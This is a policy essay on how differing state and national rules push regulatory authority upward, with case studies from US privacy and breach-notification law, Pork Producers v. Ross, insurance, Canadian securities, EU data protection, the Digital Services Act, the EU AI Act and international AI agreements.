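In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell residents when an intruder had obtained their personal data. The law took effect in July 2003 and covered any company doing business in the state, so it was a market-access rule. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, which sold personal records, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their data. Attorneys general in other states asked about their own residents, and ChoicePoint notified roughly 110,000 more people, although only California's law required notification.

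Other legislatures then passed their own laws. South Dakota and Alabama were the last to do so, a week apart in March 2018. McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50* (2018) notes that all fifty states had acted "despite constant pressure for one uniform national law". The House passed a national bill in December 2009, but the Senate did not. Federal breach rules cover particular fields, such as health care and banking.

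Companies could tolerate fifty state breach-notification laws because states copied one another. South Dakota's statute generally follows those of other states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Alabama and South Dakota to Join Breach Notification Club* (2018). A company that has dealt with one such law already knows how to identify the people whose data it lost and notify them. When another state passes a similar law, the company's lawyers check it for differences and adjust the procedure.

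Suppose a company's fixed costs are $2 million for the first law, as in the heater example, and $200,000 for each near-copy. Fifty laws then cost it $11.8 million, compared with $100 million for fifty unrelated laws. Copying therefore reduces what the company would save from a single national law by 90%, from $98 million to $9.8 million, though that is still worth some lobbying.

Companies can handle differences in strictness fairly easily. *State Data Breach Notification Laws 2018 in Review* (2019) lists deadlines for notifying people of 30 days in Colorado and Florida, 45 in Alabama, Arizona and Oregon, and 60 in Louisiana and South Dakota. A company that always notifies people within 30 days meets all of them. Other differences take more work. Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws* reports that Alabama required a notice to its attorney general if a breach affected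 more than 1,000 residents, while South Dakota set the threshold at 250.

### Consumer privacy

A consumer privacy law typically lets people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and refuse its sale or its use for targeted advertising. California passed the first broad one in 2018.

| Year | New state laws | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (California) | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 (Virginia, Colorado) | 3 |
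| 2022 | 2 (Utah, Connecticut) | 5 |
| 2023 | 8 | 13 |
| 2024 | 7 | 20 |
| 2025 | 0 | 20 |
| 2026 | 4 (Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana, Vermont) | 24 |

Some lists include only 23 states because they leave out Florida, whose law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to CodaMail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026). The Massachusetts House passed a data privacy bill 146 to 0 in June 2026, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026), but the state still had no such law in mid-November.

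The privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks the patchwork of state privacy laws looks worse than it is. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, Solove (2026) writes that the laws have more in common than not and that all of them apply to businesses outside the state. Mondaq's *The Privacy Patchwork Grows* finds that the four newest laws follow the framework of earlier ones, so companies can probably reuse much of what they built to comply with those.

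State privacy laws copied from one another are diverging, however, as Australia's companies acts did. Delaware, a state of about a million people, passed its privacy law in 2023 and tightened it in 2026. The amendment extends the law from companies holding data on at least 35,000 residents to those holding data on at least 10,000, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware updates its Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026). Companies fought the change, and a state register recorded 94 instances of lobbying on the bill. The National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026) concludes that amendments like this have done more than new laws to make the patchwork harder to follow.

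#### The federal bills

Congress has considered three comprehensive privacy bills since 2022 that would have displaced most of these laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Private lawsuits | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Both parties | Limited | A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Both parties | In the original text | A House subcommittee approved a version in May, but the full committee did not take it up in June |
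| SECURE Data Act (2026) | House Republicans | None | A House subcommittee held a hearing in June |

The 2022 bill stalled because California's lawmakers objected to losing their state's law and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted a stronger right for individuals to sue, according to Mondaq's *House GOP Unveils Landmark Comprehensive Privacy Draft Alongside GLBA Proposal* (2026). Cantwell then co-sponsored the 2024 bill, but House Republicans had concerns about its breadth and its provision for private lawsuits, and it failed even after it was revised.

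Republicans wrote the 2026 bill without consulting Democrats on the committee. It would displace any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". According to The National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026), this wording would probably also block some lawsuits under older state consumer protection and wiretap laws. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, but only after giving a company 45 days to correct a violation.

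At the June hearing, supporters called the bill a commonsense extension of existing state laws and opponents called it weak, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Both may be right. The bill largely follows the framework most states share, but Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, compares it to the industry-friendly laws of Kentucky and Virginia. A national ceiling at that level would remove protections that people in stricter states already have.

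Later in June, House members announced an agreement on a narrower bill about children's online safety, with provisions on privacy and companies that sell data (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026)). None of the comprehensive bills has passed either chamber, so consumer privacy is at the formal proposal stage. In November, a trade association for technology companies was still asking for a national framework (Jones, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (2026)).

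Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal ceiling on state rules, but it also gives residents and state officials something to lose from one. In 2018 almost any federal privacy law would have been an improvement for most Americans. By 2026 nearly half the states had their own privacy laws, and privacy campaigners had less reason to accept a weak national one.

### Following the strictest large state

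Companies can also get uniform rules without any legislature's help by following the strictest state's rule everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after California's car standards. When a state with many customers adopts a strict rule for products sold there, companies cannot afford to leave that market, so they change their products. If making two versions costs more than selling the stricter version everywhere, they sell only the stricter one. Companies that have already paid for the change may then support strict rules in other states, because those rules add nothing to their costs and burden rivals that have not changed.

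Privacy law may be producing an example of a state rule that companies follow nationwide. Some browsers can send every website a signal that the user does not want their data sold, and a group of states requires companies to honor it. Many companies guess where visitors live from their IP addresses and ignore signals from people who seem to be outside those states. In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked the attorneys general of eleven states to make clear that companies must honor signals from state residents wherever those residents are. According to the National Law Review, companies may have to accept the signals nationwide. But companies have not applied every strict state rule nationwide, and some would rather sort their customers by state than give up profitable data sales.

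A de facto standard changes who has influence without shifting power upward. Suppose companies honor the signal for people in a state that has no privacy law. That state's legislature keeps all its authority and can pass a stronger or weaker law. But the state's residents have no say over the rule they benefit from, their attorney general cannot enforce it for them, and the companies could withdraw the option at any time. Influence over the rule has moved to California and a few other states, not to the federal government.

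Companies still bear the cost of the strictest rule, and if that cost is high they may ask for a ceiling anyway, as food makers did over Vermont's labeling law.

### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

A court can free companies from a state rule before Congress acts. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, judges have long inferred from Congress's power over commerce between the states that states may not burden that commerce in certain ways, even if Congress has passed no law. The core of the doctrine is a ban on protectionism. New York once barred milk from other states unless the farmers had been paid the minimum price that New York guaranteed its own farmers. In 1935 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the law because it worked like a tariff.

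Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), judges may also strike down a law that treats local and outside businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

When a court strikes down a state rule, companies no longer need Congress to remove it. The states lose some power, but a central regulator doesn't necessarily take their place. Scharpf found the same gap in the EU. When a court upholds the rule, companies can comply, leave the state's market or take their complaint to Congress.

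#### The Pork Producers case

In 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, and of pork from those pigs' offspring. California buys about 13 percent of the country's pork and imports almost all of it, so farms and meat companies outside the state would initially bear most of the cost. Pork producers estimated that compliance would raise farms' production costs by 9.2 percent.

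Pork producers sued over California's Proposition 12, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. The producers conceded that the law treated California's farmers and outside farmers alike, but argued that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that many, maybe most, state laws affect conduct elsewhere. For example, a state's income tax may lead people to move. Proposition 12 applied only to pork that companies chose to sell in California, and Gorsuch distinguished it from a law that directly regulates transactions in other states between people with no connection to the state that passed it.

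The justices divided on the producers' second argument, that the law failed the *Pike* test.

| Justices | Can judges weigh this law's burdens against its benefits? | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Would they let the suit continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Yes |

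To win, the producers needed five justices who each answered yes to both questions. Six thought judges could do the weighing and five thought the burden was plausibly substantial, but only four thought both, so the producers lost 5 to 4. The ruling gives states firm protection against the first argument but less against the second, and a challenger with better evidence of harm might win.

*Ross* also weakens Hayek's argument in the United States. Proposition 12 is a process rule, because it covers how farmers keep sows, which doesn't change how the pork looks. But it also controls market access, a combination that EU law generally ruled out in Scharpf's account. Even the pork producers accepted that a state may sometimes ban the sale of goods made with child labor, one of Hayek's own examples. But a sales ban protects a state's producers only within that state. In other states, they still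 compete with rivals who don't bear the cost of complying.

#### One state's voters and everyone else

Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained that California was imposing its moral and policy preferences on the rest of the country. He thought that most farmers could not practically keep California-bound pigs separate or give up 13 percent of the market, and that Proposition 12 would therefore govern farms in Iowa and North Carolina whose owners could not vote on it. He also saw it as a blueprint for other states, which might ban fruit picked by people in the country unlawfully or goods made by workers paid less than $20 an hour.

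Gorsuch replied, in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, that this reasoning would give small states more power than large ones. Voters in Wyoming could ban products that voters in California could not, because California's market is too valuable for producers to leave. He added that many states ban the sale of horsemeat for human consumption, which also harms producers elsewhere. In another part of the opinion, three other justices agreed with him that farmers could change all their farms, separate the pigs meant for California or leave that market to competitors. Some smaller producers had told the Court that they welcomed the opportunity.

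Kavanaugh is right that the pig farmers have no vote in California, but his complaint is weaker because they are represented in Congress, where Iowa has as many senators as California. The Court pointed out that Congress can displace state rules with a national one. In 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019, members introduced bills to limit state farm rules, but Congress had passed none of them by the time of the ruling.

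### Recognizing another state's approval

States can also reduce the burden of separate regulation through mutual recognition, in which a company gets approval from one state's regulator and the others accept it instead of repeating the review. The states' rules need not be identical, but each regulator has to trust the others not to attract business by approving companies too easily. States therefore usually agree on minimum standards first.

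#### Insurance in the United States

For decades American courts held that insurance was not interstate commerce, so the states regulated it. In 1944 the Supreme Court reversed this position in a federal price-fixing case against an association of fire insurers. The decision gave Congress power over insurance and put many state insurance laws and taxes in doubt.

Nine months later, Congress returned insurance regulation to the states with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which declares that state regulation of insurance is in the public interest. Under the Act, a general federal statute does not override a state insurance law unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that applied only to insurers from other states, because Congress had consented. Congress can therefore permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause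 would otherwise bar, including laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

That left insurers with a separate regulator in every state. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an organization of state regulators founded in 1871, reduced the duplication by writing model laws for legislatures to copy. After several large insurers failed in the 1980s, a House subcommittee criticized state supervision in its 1990 report *Failed Promises*, and its chair later proposed a federal regulator. The association had meanwhile begun accrediting state insurance departments that met its standards. Accredited states generally accept the financial examination that an insurer's home state carries out. Most states have also joined a compact that lets a company file a life insurance product once for approval in all of them.

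In 2006 and 2007, members of Congress proposed letting insurers choose a federal regulator instead of state ones. Many large life insurers wanted this, but many smaller insurers, independent agents and state regulators opposed it, and neither bill passed. The financial reform law of 2010 created a Federal Insurance Office, but it mostly monitors the industry and has little power to regulate it. Health insurance is an exception, because the Affordable Care Act set federal minimum standards for it that same year.

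#### Securities in Canada

Canada has thirteen securities regulators, one for each province and territory. Since 2008 most of them have used a "passport" system. A company that wants to sell shares across the country deals with its principal regulator, usually the one where its head office is. That regulator's approval takes effect automatically in the other participating provinces. Ontario never joined, but the others accept its decisions and it coordinates its reviews with theirs. The regulators write many of their rules together.

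The Canadian federal government wanted a national securities regulator. In 2010 it published a draft act and asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Parliament could pass it. The Court answered no in 2011. Parliament may regulate trade affecting the country as a whole, but most of the draft dealt with everyday contracts and property within a province, which are for the provinces to regulate. The Court thought Parliament could act on dangers to the whole financial system, and suggested that the two levels of government cooperate.

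Ottawa and several provinces then planned a joint regulator. Participating provinces would pass the same act, and a federal act would deal with risks to the financial system. Quebec challenged the plan and won in its own court of appeal, but the Supreme Court upheld the plan in 2018 because provincial legislatures would remain free to reject or change the common text. The organization preparing the joint regulator stopped work in 2021, before the regulator opened. Quebec and Alberta had refused to take part, and companies could already use the passport.

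The 2011 ruling therefore kept Ottawa from simply taking over the field, but it does not explain why the joint plan failed after the Court had approved it. The likelier reasons are the working arrangements between the provinces and the opposition of two large ones. The case ended at the formal proposal stage.

### Two levels as a hedge

Some scholars would keep both state and national regulators active, even if companies would rather deal with only one. *Federalism Hedging, Entrenchment, and the Climate Challenge* (Buzbee, 2017) compares overlapping regulation to an investor's hedge. Either level may fail because its officials make mistakes or lose interest, or because the regulated industry gains too much influence. If both can act, one can correct the other or learn from it. Businesses also invest in complying with both sets of rules, which makes it harder for a new government to abandon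 the policy.

Suppose each level of government has a 30 percent chance of failing to regulate an industry effectively. If only one level regulates, the public has a 30 percent chance of going without effective regulation. If both regulate and their failures are independent, that chance falls to 9 percent. But if the same lobbying defeats both levels, it stays close to 30 percent, and companies pay to comply with two sets of rules that are little more reliable than one.

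Privacy enforcement supports the case for hedging. As Null points out, the Texas law is fairly weak on paper, but a well-funded and motivated attorney general has made the state one of the country's leading privacy enforcers. California created its own privacy agency. Few people would have predicted Texas's prominence in 2018, and a single national regulator chosen then might have been much less active. The case for hedging is weaker where states have to coordinate. *"Maladaptive" Federalism* argues that structural barriers can keep state energy and climate programs from working together, so having many active states does not guarantee an effective policy.

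### Conditions that kept power with the states

Companies lobbied hard for a federal privacy law before California's took effect on January 1, 2020, but Congress did not pass one. The approaching deadline was not enough, although similar deadlines had preceded the national laws on email and food labels.

The terms of the proposed federal limits on state rules may better explain why some bills passed and others failed. In 1967 Congress let California keep its car standards, and in 2016 it preserved many older state rules on chemicals. The federal privacy bills would have required California to give up more than its lawmakers would accept. Email is an exception. Congress overrode California's strict email law with nearly unanimous support, but that law had not yet taken effect, so nobody had come to rely on it.

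Another condition is a way to reduce differences between jurisdictions without a central law. Insurance and Canadian securities regulators have permanent organizations that write common rules and arrange for recognition across jurisdictions. Breach and privacy laws have no equally strong organization and depend on legislatures copying one another, as some now do with laws on AI models. Their uniformity is therefore easier to lose, especially since a state like Delaware can amend its own text at any time.

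Cooperation between states also depends on the courts. Australia's High Court undermined the states' joint scheme for company law, but Canada's Supreme Court blocked a full federal takeover of securities regulation and left the provinces' passport system in place.

Lastly, for state rules to stay in place, the industry must be able to tolerate the strictest one, or at least be divided about replacing it. When states copy or recognize each other's rules, companies face lower costs from dealing with many regulators, and those costs were most of what insurers and share issuers complained about. This would have done little for fuel companies, which object to how strict California's car rules are.

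## From member states to the European Union and beyond

The US Congress can usually regulate a national industry even if no state has done so. In the EU, differences between national rules can give the EU a legal power it would otherwise lack. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonize national laws so that the internal market can work. A law under this article needs a majority in the European Parliament and the votes of at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A member state can therefore lose authority over a subject even if it votes against the law.

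### Differing rules as a legal ground

In 1998 the EU used an earlier version of Article 114 to ban almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship through a directive, a type of EU law that member states must carry out through their own laws. Germany sued, and the Court of Justice (2000) annulled the directive. The treaties did not let the EU harmonize health law for its own sake. The Court held that lawmakers could act mainly for health reasons, but the directive also had to improve the internal market.

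The article does not give the EU "a general power to regulate the internal market". Differences between national laws, or an abstract risk that they will hinder trade, are not enough to justify using the article. The EU may act to prevent future obstacles, but only if the obstacles are likely and the EU law is designed to prevent them.

The judges would have accepted a ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines and newspapers. No country was yet blocking foreign magazines that carried them, but national laws were becoming stricter, so obstacles to trade would probably arise. The judges objected to the ban on advertising on posters, café parasols and ashtrays because it did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also let member states set stricter rules without guaranteeing that products that complied with it could circulate freely. A directive that sets only minimum standards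 is therefore hard to justify under Article 114, since it leaves obstacles to trade in place.

Article 114 also covers distortions of competition if they are appreciable. Advertising agencies in lenient countries had an advantage over others, but the Court of Justice called its effects on competition remote and indirect. The Court contrasted this advantage with differences in production costs, such as those that had led to a 1989 directive on waste from titanium dioxide factories. National rules on factory waste are location rules, so under EU law the disadvantage Hayek described can be a ground for central rules, as can the obstacles that differing market-access rules create.

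The ruling narrowed the EU's power without doing it much lasting damage. In 2003 the EU banned tobacco advertising in the press, on radio and online, as well as tobacco sponsorship of events with cross-border effects. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited*, written while a convention was reconsidering the treaties, reports a consensus there for keeping the harmonization power and attributes it partly to the limits the Court had set.

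The reasons EU lawmakers give for a law are limited evidence for the claim, because to use Article 114 they have to argue that national rules differ or soon will, whatever their real motives. Congress could have regulated commercial email without any such argument, so its findings about differing state laws are better evidence of why it acted. For EU laws, the order of events and the conduct of companies and regulators deserve more weight than the stated reasons.

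### Data protection, from Hesse to the EU

Data protection law moved from a German Land to the EU in less than fifty years.

| Year | Law | Whom it covered | What it left to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Hesse's act | Hesse's own public bodies | Not applicable |
| 1977 | German federal act | Federal agencies and private companies | Most data held by Länder agencies |
| 1995 | EU directive | Companies and most public bodies in every member state | Detailed lawmaking and supervision |
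| 2016 | EU regulation | The same, plus many foreign companies serving people in the EU | Supervision and some exceptions |

#### Hesse and the federal act

In the 1960s, Hesse planned to computerize its administration on a large scale, and in October 1970 it adopted what was probably the world's first data protection law. The law applied to Hesse's own offices, which could not relocate to another state to avoid it. It did not burden companies, so they did not need a federal ceiling to override it. Neither Hayek's route nor defensive preemption can therefore explain the federal act that followed in 1977.

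Hesse more likely mattered as an example, by showing that a legislature could write such a law and that an independent commissioner could supervise it. But federal lawmakers had their own reasons to act, because computers also let federal agencies and private companies collect and combine information about people, and Hesse's law covered neither. They might well have acted within a few years anyway.

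The federal act soon influenced state law in turn. *Sechster Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1977), the annual report of Hesse's data protection commissioner, proposes a new state act. The commissioner submitted it in March 1977, less than two months after the date of the federal act, and Hesse adopted a new law in 1978.

#### National laws and the directive

The step from national laws to the EU directive fits the claim better. Sweden adopted a national law in 1973, and Germany, France and others followed. Some of these laws let regulators block transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. In 1989 the French regulator refused to let Fiat's French subsidiary send personnel records to its parent company in Italy, which had no data protection law, until the company promised by contract to protect them. National rules were now blocking data transfers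 within a market that was supposed to be open.

The Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990, and the EU adopted it in October 1995. The political scientist Abraham Newman, in *Protectors of Privacy* (2008), gives much of the credit to national data protection regulators, who used their power over data transfers to press for European rules while much of industry resisted. They resembled officials who demand a minimum standard because they fear that an activity will move somewhere more lenient, except that these regulators could block data from leaving.

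Germany's federal act was only one influence on the directive. The European Parliament had held a hearing on data protection in 1978, when several member states still had no law on it. According to CLARIN's *Sources of Data Protection Law*, a guide from a European research network, early national laws inspired guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1980 and a treaty known as Convention 108 in 1981. Both helped shape the later EU law. The treaty was open to countries outside the EU and came fourteen years before the directive, so the rules did not move from national to EU to international level in that order.

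#### The directive and the regulation

Each member state had to turn the 1995 directive into national law, and the resulting laws differed. In 2012 the Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. In *The Development of Digital Human Rights in the European Union*, Dowd describes the EU's data protection policies as the most restrictive among democracies.

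The EU wanted a regulation because member states had implemented the directive differently, but authority over data protection had already shifted to the EU in 1995, before those differences arose. The EU also no longer needed Article 114, because the Lisbon Treaty had given it a separate power over data protection in 2009. The regulation's drafters therefore had less legal reason to exaggerate the differences between national laws.

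National authorities still do most of the enforcement, but a European board of regulators can overrule them in cross-border cases. In 2021 the Irish regulator planned to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million. The board told it to reconsider, and the final fine was €225 million. The case therefore counts as having reached the enforcement stage.

Hesse, which wrote the first data protection law, still has its own data protection act and regulator. According to DataGuidance's *Hesse*, the current act covers matters such as exemptions for the public sector and limits on individual rights. It fills in the parts of an EU law that leave the state a choice.

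### Online content and the Digital Services Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act took effect in October 2017. It required social networks with more than two million users in Germany to remove clearly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Companies that failed to set up a proper system for this risked fines of up to €50 million. France passed a similar law in 2020, but its Constitutional Council struck down the main duties. Austria's law took effect in 2021.

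The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 made these national content rules, which looked like market-access rules, work partly like location rules. Under the directive, an online company answered mainly to the law of the member state where it was established, and other member states could make exceptions only in limited circumstances. Many large American platforms had chosen Ireland, so they could legally serve Germans from Dublin under Irish law.

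Google, Meta and TikTok used this principle against Austria. In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a member state could not impose general duties of this kind on platforms established elsewhere in the EU. The lawsuit served both the companies, which wanted to escape Austrian law, and the Commission, which wanted to prevent a patchwork of national laws.

By then the EU had adopted a central law. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* describes how member states passed laws on particular subjects between the E-Commerce Directive and the Digital Services Act. The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2022, five years after Germany's law took effect. The ruling on Austria came too late to have caused the Act, but the legal weakness of national content laws was already known in 2020.

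Power probably moved to the European Union by both routes. Governments that wanted stricter rules could not be sure of enforcing them against companies in Ireland, which is close to Hayek's argument. Companies facing several national laws also had a reason to prefer one European law.

It is harder to judge how much of this to credit to Germany. The European Commission gave "legal fragmentation" its own annex in its impact assessment, as one would expect for a law under Article 114. The European Parliament had also asked for new rules, and in its proposal the Commission took account of two Parliament resolutions, one of them on improving the single market. The existing directive was twenty years old and predated nearly all the large social networks. Germany's law probably affected the timing and some of the content of the new EU rules, but the EU left out the German law's fixed 24-hour deadline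 and would likely have updated its rules anyway.

The Digital Services Act clearly transferred regulatory power from member states to the EU. The European Commission describes the act as a fully harmonized framework that "exhaustively regulates" online intermediary services, and Germany repealed most of its own law in 2024. The Commission is mainly responsible for supervising platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, while national authorities supervise smaller ones. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the act.

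### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, looks like another case of this kind. Its recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, warn that diverging national rules "may lead to the fragmentation of the internal market" and add that some member states have already "explored" adopting their own rules.

When the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, no member state had a general law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) made the case for the proposal, and the national measures it cited to show fragmentation were mostly voluntary or still under discussion:

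- An official commission in Germany had recommended rules with five levels of risk.
- Malta had introduced voluntary certification, and Denmark had a prototype of a data ethics seal.
- Finland had issued recommendations for self-regulation.
- Spain was working on a code of ethics, and Italy was planning certificates.
- Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden were among the countries considering binding legislation.

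Some countries had narrower laws that affected AI, such as Germany's 2017 rules on automated driving, but there was no patchwork of general AI laws for the AI Act to replace.

#### Acting before the patchwork

The lack of national AI laws does not make the act invalid, since the Court allows the EU to prevent obstacles that are likely to arise. But the evidence was thinner than in the tobacco case, where several member states had already restricted advertising and their laws were getting stricter. For AI, the Commission had to use plans and recommendations to predict what national legislatures would do.

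In 2021, the European Commission also predicted a race to the bottom. AI companies could move to the member state with the lightest rules and serve the whole EU from there, and other member states might respond by restricting access to their markets. The Commission expected differing national rules to hurt small companies most. These forecasts are the economic arguments behind both routes to central power.

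Fragmentation was the last of six problems on the Commission's list. The others included risks to safety and fundamental rights, weak enforcement powers and public mistrust of AI. Any of these might have led to a proposal for an AI law. The Commission also hoped to protect Europe's "digital sovereignty" and influence global standards, goals that twenty-seven national laws would not have served well.

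Member states asked for central rules before they had many AI rules of their own. In 2020, fourteen of them signed a paper that recognized the risk of fragmentation and called for a common framework. All member states supported coordinated EU action when they responded to an earlier Commission paper on AI. The case therefore cannot show that state AI rules caused the shift, but it supports the weaker claim that the prospect of differing rules helps move authority upward.

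*The Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal and its Implications for Member States*, published by EIPA, a European institute that trains public officials, concluded that the draft would prevent member states from regulating AI nationally, with some exceptions. The final act does not cover military uses, and it lets member states give workers more protection when employers use AI. For many other uses, member states cannot set stricter rules than the act does. Italy passed a general AI law in September 2025, after the EU act, and that law had to fit within it.

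#### Who supervises what

The 2021 plan left supervision mostly to national authorities, with a European board to help them cooperate. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Lawmakers added those duties during the negotiations and gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce them through its AI Office.

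| Subject | Main supervisor | Dates under the amended act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The Commission | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Banned uses of AI | National authorities | First bans since February 2, 2025 |
| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring | National authorities | Duties from December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | National authorities | Duties from August 2, 2028 |

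The Commission probably got authority over general-purpose AI models because a few companies make the most capable ones and offer the same models throughout the EU, and because twenty-seven national authorities would have had to compete for the small number of people who can evaluate them. Differing national rules cannot be the reason, since no member state had a law about such models. France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, argued in November 2023 against binding rules for them and preferred codes of conduct.

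Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to correct, restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The case remains at the enactment stage until the Commission uses these powers to make a developer comply.

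The division of supervision is less neat than the table suggests. Under the original act, the AI Office could also supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making that power exclusive to the office and extending central supervision to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It argued for simpler supervision of companies that operate across the EU. The proposal sought more centralization in a field the EU already regulated.

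That proposal was part of a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reported that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added bans, effective December 2, 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The postponement creates a temporary gap. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers does not have to meet the act's high-risk duties until December 2027, and a member state that passed an equivalent law before then would risk conflict with the act. This resembles null preemption, although data protection, consumer and anti-discrimination law still apply.

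### Beyond the EU

The claim depends on open borders between jurisdictions and a legislature above them that can impose a common rule, and these conditions mostly fail between countries. A country with strict rules can keep out competitors that don't follow them by using tariffs, product bans or limits on data transfers. No world legislature can adopt a common rule over a country's objection, so a company that dislikes differing national rules can at most ask its own government to put pressure on the others. In August 2025, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules and taxes he considered unfair to American companies.

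Countries can still make treaties, and national rules sometimes lead to one. They led to Convention 108, which tried to keep personal data moving between the countries that joined. The power to stop data at the border can thus create a reason to negotiate. But each country had to consent to the treaty, and each continued to write and enforce its own data protection law.

#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

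The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on September 5, 2024. According to the Council of Europe, work on the treaty began in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped draft it.

The convention's preamble gives human rights, democracy and the rule of law as reasons for the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). It mentions discrimination, surveillance and censorship, as well as the work of other international and supranational organizations, but not differing state, regional or national AI rules. This omission is better evidence of the drafters' motives than a similar omission in an EU law would be, because the drafters had no legal need to cite fragmentation or to avoid mentioning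 it.

A clause in the treaty also lets a federal country limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its states, although the treaty must still bind the central government. Where a matter belongs to the states, the federal government must tell them about the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. A country that uses this clause can join without taking any lawmaking power from its states. The treaty also sets only minimum standards, which countries may exceed.

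The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, including three by members of the Council of Europe. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government treaty record on Overheid.nl, dates the EU's ratification to May 15, 2026. The EU was still the only party in late September, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The treaty comes into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories had ratified at the end of September, it could not have applied before January 2027. The case therefore remains at the formal proposal stage in early December 2026.

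Portfolio reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, considers the convention "expressive hard law", a binding treaty in form that for now works mainly as a signal. Signing improves a government's reputation somewhat, while ratification may require a parliamentary vote and new domestic laws. Signing also has a modest legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Convention 108 took more than four years to come into force, so slow progress does not prove that this treaty will fail.

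EU member states may already have transferred some of their authority over AI treaties to the EU. The Council of Europe lists the EU as a signatory to the treaty, but does not list any member state. EU law generally gives the EU the sole power to make treaties that could affect its common rules, so by adopting the AI Act, member states also gave up much of their freedom to make treaties on the same subject.

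#### The US-China dialogue

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, described the agreement as coming at a time of tension between the two countries over AI. China's government confirmed the dialogue the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

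ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The statements set no common rule for companies and create no body that could make one. Their passages on AI do not mention American state laws or Chinese local rules.

On November 10, before another meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

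These reasons concern danger and rivalry between two countries, and none of them involves state or regional regulation. The dialogue also does not reach the first stage on the scale, because the two governments agreed to exchange information and did not ask for a central rule. They could negotiate one later, but either could refuse to sign it, and the United States would still have to decide whether Congress or the states should carry it out.

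## Rules on AI models

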